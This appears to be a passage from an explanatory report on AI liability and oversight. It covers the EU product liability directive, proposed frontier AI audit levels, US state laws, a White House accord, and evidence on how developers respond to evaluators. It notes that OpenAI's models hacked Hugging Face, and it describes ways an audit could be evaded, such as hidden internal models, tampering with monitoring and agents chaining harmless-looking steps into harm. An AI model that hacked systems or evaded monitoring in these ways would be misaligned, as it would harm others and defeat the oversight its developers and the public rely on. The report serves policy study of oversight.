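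The directive settles the long-running question of whether software is a product by defining it as one, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A company that develops an AI system therefore counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. While the software remains under its control, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

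The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a victim can claim the full amount from either. This makes it harder for two companies to escape liability by blaming each other. However, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover the money from that company.

Victims normally still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

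- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm;
- the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Even if the company discloses everything, the case may be too technical for the victim to prove. If proving a defect or a causal link is excessively difficult, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like the one in Key Largo, a carmaker that said it could not find the crash data would risk a presumption that its car was defective.

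The directive also keeps an older rule that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the full compensation in the Florida case instead of 33%, and could then have tried to recover some of the money from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so the total would probably have been much lower.

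Strict liability closes most of Matthias's gap for compensation, since a victim can be paid even if nobody foresaw the failure. But a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though national governments can restrict this defence. Strict liability also does little to settle who was morally to blame, and an insurer may pay the claim without anyone at the company having to explain a decision.

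The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the directive would help the family of a killed pedestrian but not a job applicant rejected by biased software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national negligence laws, but withdrew it in 2025.

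## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

Researchers and legislators want checks on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, before their models cause harm, partly because some of the harms they fear would be too large for any company to pay for. Lawsuits can expose a company's records only after the harm, as when a court orders a carmaker to hand over crash data. Outsiders can already test a released model, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face-analysis software, but they cannot see the models a company uses only internally or how its managers decide that a model is ready for release.

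Frontier developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside organisations recurred among the rest, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### What an auditor would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information should audit the largest AI developers. Many of the paper's researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties, but their employers could win business if developers adopt the proposal.

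The auditor would have two tasks. One is to verify what the company claims, for instance that it trained a model with a certain amount of computing power. The other is to judge the company's systems and practices against its own safety policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Both tasks cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a model, for example to attack computer networks;
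- a model doing something that its developer and users did not intend, such as permanently deleting important files;
- thieves stealing a model or its users' data, or saboteurs tampering with a model;
- harms that develop as people interact with AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is fair evidence that the list covers familiar harms, but past incidents cannot show whether it covers new ones. The researchers deliberately left out slow social changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

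### Why testing the model is not enough

An audit can be accurate about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine a company's best-known chatbot while a riskier version, with fewer restrictions, runs inside the company or at one customer's office. The company may change a system after the audit, and the same model can become more dangerous if engineers let it use new tools or relax the filter on its answers. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may, as an agent, carry out a long series of harmless-looking steps that together cause harm. A company may also protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly. A thief who copied the weights could run the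 model without any of the product's safeguards.

Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models and software. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that cannot account for how it used its chips may have trained a model that the auditors do not know about. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps auditors judge the other evidence. For example, a favourable test report is less convincing if managers were pressing the team that wrote it to approve a launch.

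### Four levels of assurance

Examining all of this thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and some of it is not yet possible. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards were very poor.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
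|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between the documents and what staff do; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to models' internals; test logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sustained concealment |
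| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware inspections; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

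Even at level 1, auditors would have more access than a customer, because they could switch off some of the safeguards to see what could happen if those safeguards failed. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work in the company's offices or on monitored computers, much as merger advisers do with confidential files. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as is established practice in financial auditing.

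Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and tentatively expected level 3 to become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. Both levels require reliably tracking how a company uses its chips, which remains technically difficult.

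Until those methods exist, audits will be much better at finding mistakes than at finding fraud. At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 4 is meant for situations where nobody would accept that assumption, such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and releases only those that pass. This claim is about both the models and the company's conduct.

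At level 1, the auditors have three weeks. They write 60 test tasks that the company has not seen, and the model completes none of them. By a standard statistical calculation, its true success rate on such tasks could still be almost 5%, and a more skilful attacker might get it to succeed more often. The auditors also read the release policy and interview a few key staff. They could then report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they would be taking the company's word that it ran its own tests properly and followed the policy.

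At level 2, the auditors spend several months on the claim. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and read the logs, where they might find that the company tried five ways of running a test and published only the most favourable result. They check that the model customers are using is the one the company tested. They also read the record of the release decision and ask staff in different departments how the company reached it. If everything matches, they can confirm that the company followed its rule for this release, but they could still miss a second model that nobody mentioned.

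Level 2 is therefore the first level that provides much evidence about the company's conduct. It would not settle whether the company's pass mark was strict enough. Raji and colleagues' internal auditors had the same difficulty with their photo booth.

### The first assessments inside companies

Auditors have begun to work inside frontier developers, though not yet on this scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a company gave outside evaluators access to its internal systems and staff.

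In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had come to hack Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

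The Anthropic assessment shows that a single outsider with good access can find problems that employees have missed. But both assessments were far shorter and narrower than a level 2 audit, so neither provides much evidence about the company as a whole.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether the omissions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a reply explaining which recommendations it would adopt. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement, in which the company and an oversight body receive the full report and the public gets a statement of what the assessors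 examined, their conclusions and the limitations. The separate oversight body matters because a company could quietly ignore the full report if no one else received it.

### What American states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that it was designed for a situation in which acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could expose people to serious risks. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims.

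The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares developers' duties in California and New York. Both states make large frontier developers publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks. California requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue, far below the European Commission's maximum fine.

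According to Brundage and colleagues, the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence.

Outsiders cannot learn from either framework whether the company does what it says. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that the audits start in 2028 and that no other state had required them before.

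A compliance audit is narrower than the audit Brundage and colleagues propose. It checks whether a company has met its legal duties, one of which is to publish a framework that the company writes itself. A careless company that promises little could therefore face an easier audit than a cautious one. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little an audit can mean when the law leaves its quality largely to the auditor and the company paying for it. Illinois has until 2028 to set clearer expectations.

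### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

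The accord followed the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. (The December list includes SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.)

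| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

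A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. It could also hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and it would set those standards itself.

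The accord is still an improvement on a list of values because it names definite arrangements. In January, the public will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. The task force also gives the companies an outside body to report to, although it has no stated power under the accord to punish them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

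The accord also leaves open who may conduct the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that excluded less established competitors. Her criticism is still sound, and Brundage and colleagues had asked for most of the same safeguards eight months before the accord.

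### A promise the company can take back

Voluntary commitments can be fragile. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to hold back under certain conditions whether or not its competitors did the same. Companies have an incentive to drop such promises because a company that pauses alone bears all the losses and may not make the world much safer if its rivals carry on. Brundage and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in auditing, where a company that pays for rigorous audits could fall behind those that do not.

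Critics dispute that a company should be free to revise its promises. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision, and the statement criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Anthropic's competitive position may be a good reason to revise the promise, but it was presumably just as foreseeable when the company made the promise.

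No one outside Anthropic could block the change to its promise. A company has to persuade legislators to change a law, or the other party to change a contract, but Anthropic could rewrite its own policy and accept some criticism. An audit against that policy would not have prevented this, because the company would have complied with the new text once the promise was removed. But an auditor could have reported what had changed and whether the risks had changed too.

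Charnock and colleagues report that later in 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators the same access as employees. These promises are useful because evaluators inside a company could notice if it broke its other promises. But each company can also withdraw its promise unilaterally, unless it agrees to terms with the evaluators that it cannot change alone.

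### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An audit achieves little if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of how companies respond to audits. Its first author, Stephen Casper, has argued for stronger audits elsewhere, as a contributor to the proposals by Brundage and Charnock.

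The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

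The researchers then searched for a response to each of the 179 findings. They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. By this test, 154 findings, or 86%, had no adequate response. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

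The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, though nobody can say by how much. A company that fixed a problem without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. Evaluators may also report a weakness privately, and if the company repairs it before release, the finding may never appear in a published report. Brundage and colleagues say that British and American government institutes have found problems this way that developers then fixed. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings in the study.

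The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted. In the face-analysis audits, by contrast, researchers retested the products and measured the improvement. Frontier models change often and have many more abilities to check, so a repair is harder to confirm from outside. The published replies that Charnock and colleagues recommend would help with little effort, because a company would have to state what it had done about each finding, and assessors could check this in the next assessment.

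### Whether auditors can be independent and keep up

The most familiar objection is that the company pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may soften a report to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues accept this and cite recurring problems in other industries where companies choose their own auditors. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

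They also want to replace the system in which audited companies pay their auditors directly, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, the companies are instead to choose and hire their own auditors by that date.

Limits on the share of its fees an auditor can earn from one client would be hard to apply. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%. If a specialist firm worked only for the six companies in the accord and earned equal fees from each, each would supply about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work. Large accounting firms could easily meet a low limit, but they would have to hire or subcontract technical experts.

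Those experts are scarce, and many of them own shares in frontier developers. The proposed solution is to let experts with shares contribute to narrow technical parts of an audit, with public disclosure, while someone without shares leads it. This seems like a reasonable compromise for now. Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, according to Basu.

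Critics also point out that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. Brundage and colleagues admit that no accepted criteria are detailed enough, although a group of evaluators has published a first standard on matters such as access and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises on designing valid tests and observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Developers' technical advice is valuable, but they should not have the final say on the standards by which others judge them. Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, which makes an independent body more important.

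Models also change faster than auditors can write reports. An audit of a model in March may be of little use for judging the version that customers use in May. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it would lapse when the company made an important change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for smaller changes. This is good in principle, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a conclusion. The company would never hold a valid audit if the threshold were too low, and the audit would mislead people if it were too high.

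*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not really independent of AI companies, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the companies. When outsiders test a model for dangers and find none, people may treat it as safe, although the company has not shown that it is.

This is a fair criticism of level 1, where auditors typically conclude that they found no evidence of a problem. It applies less to level 2, where the company has to supply a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and the auditors check most or all of it. A gap in the evidence then counts against the company. But an auditor's rejection of a safety case does not by itself stop a release. In the European Union, the Commission could restrict the model based on the auditor's findings, whereas under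 the White House accord the decision would stay with the company and its board.
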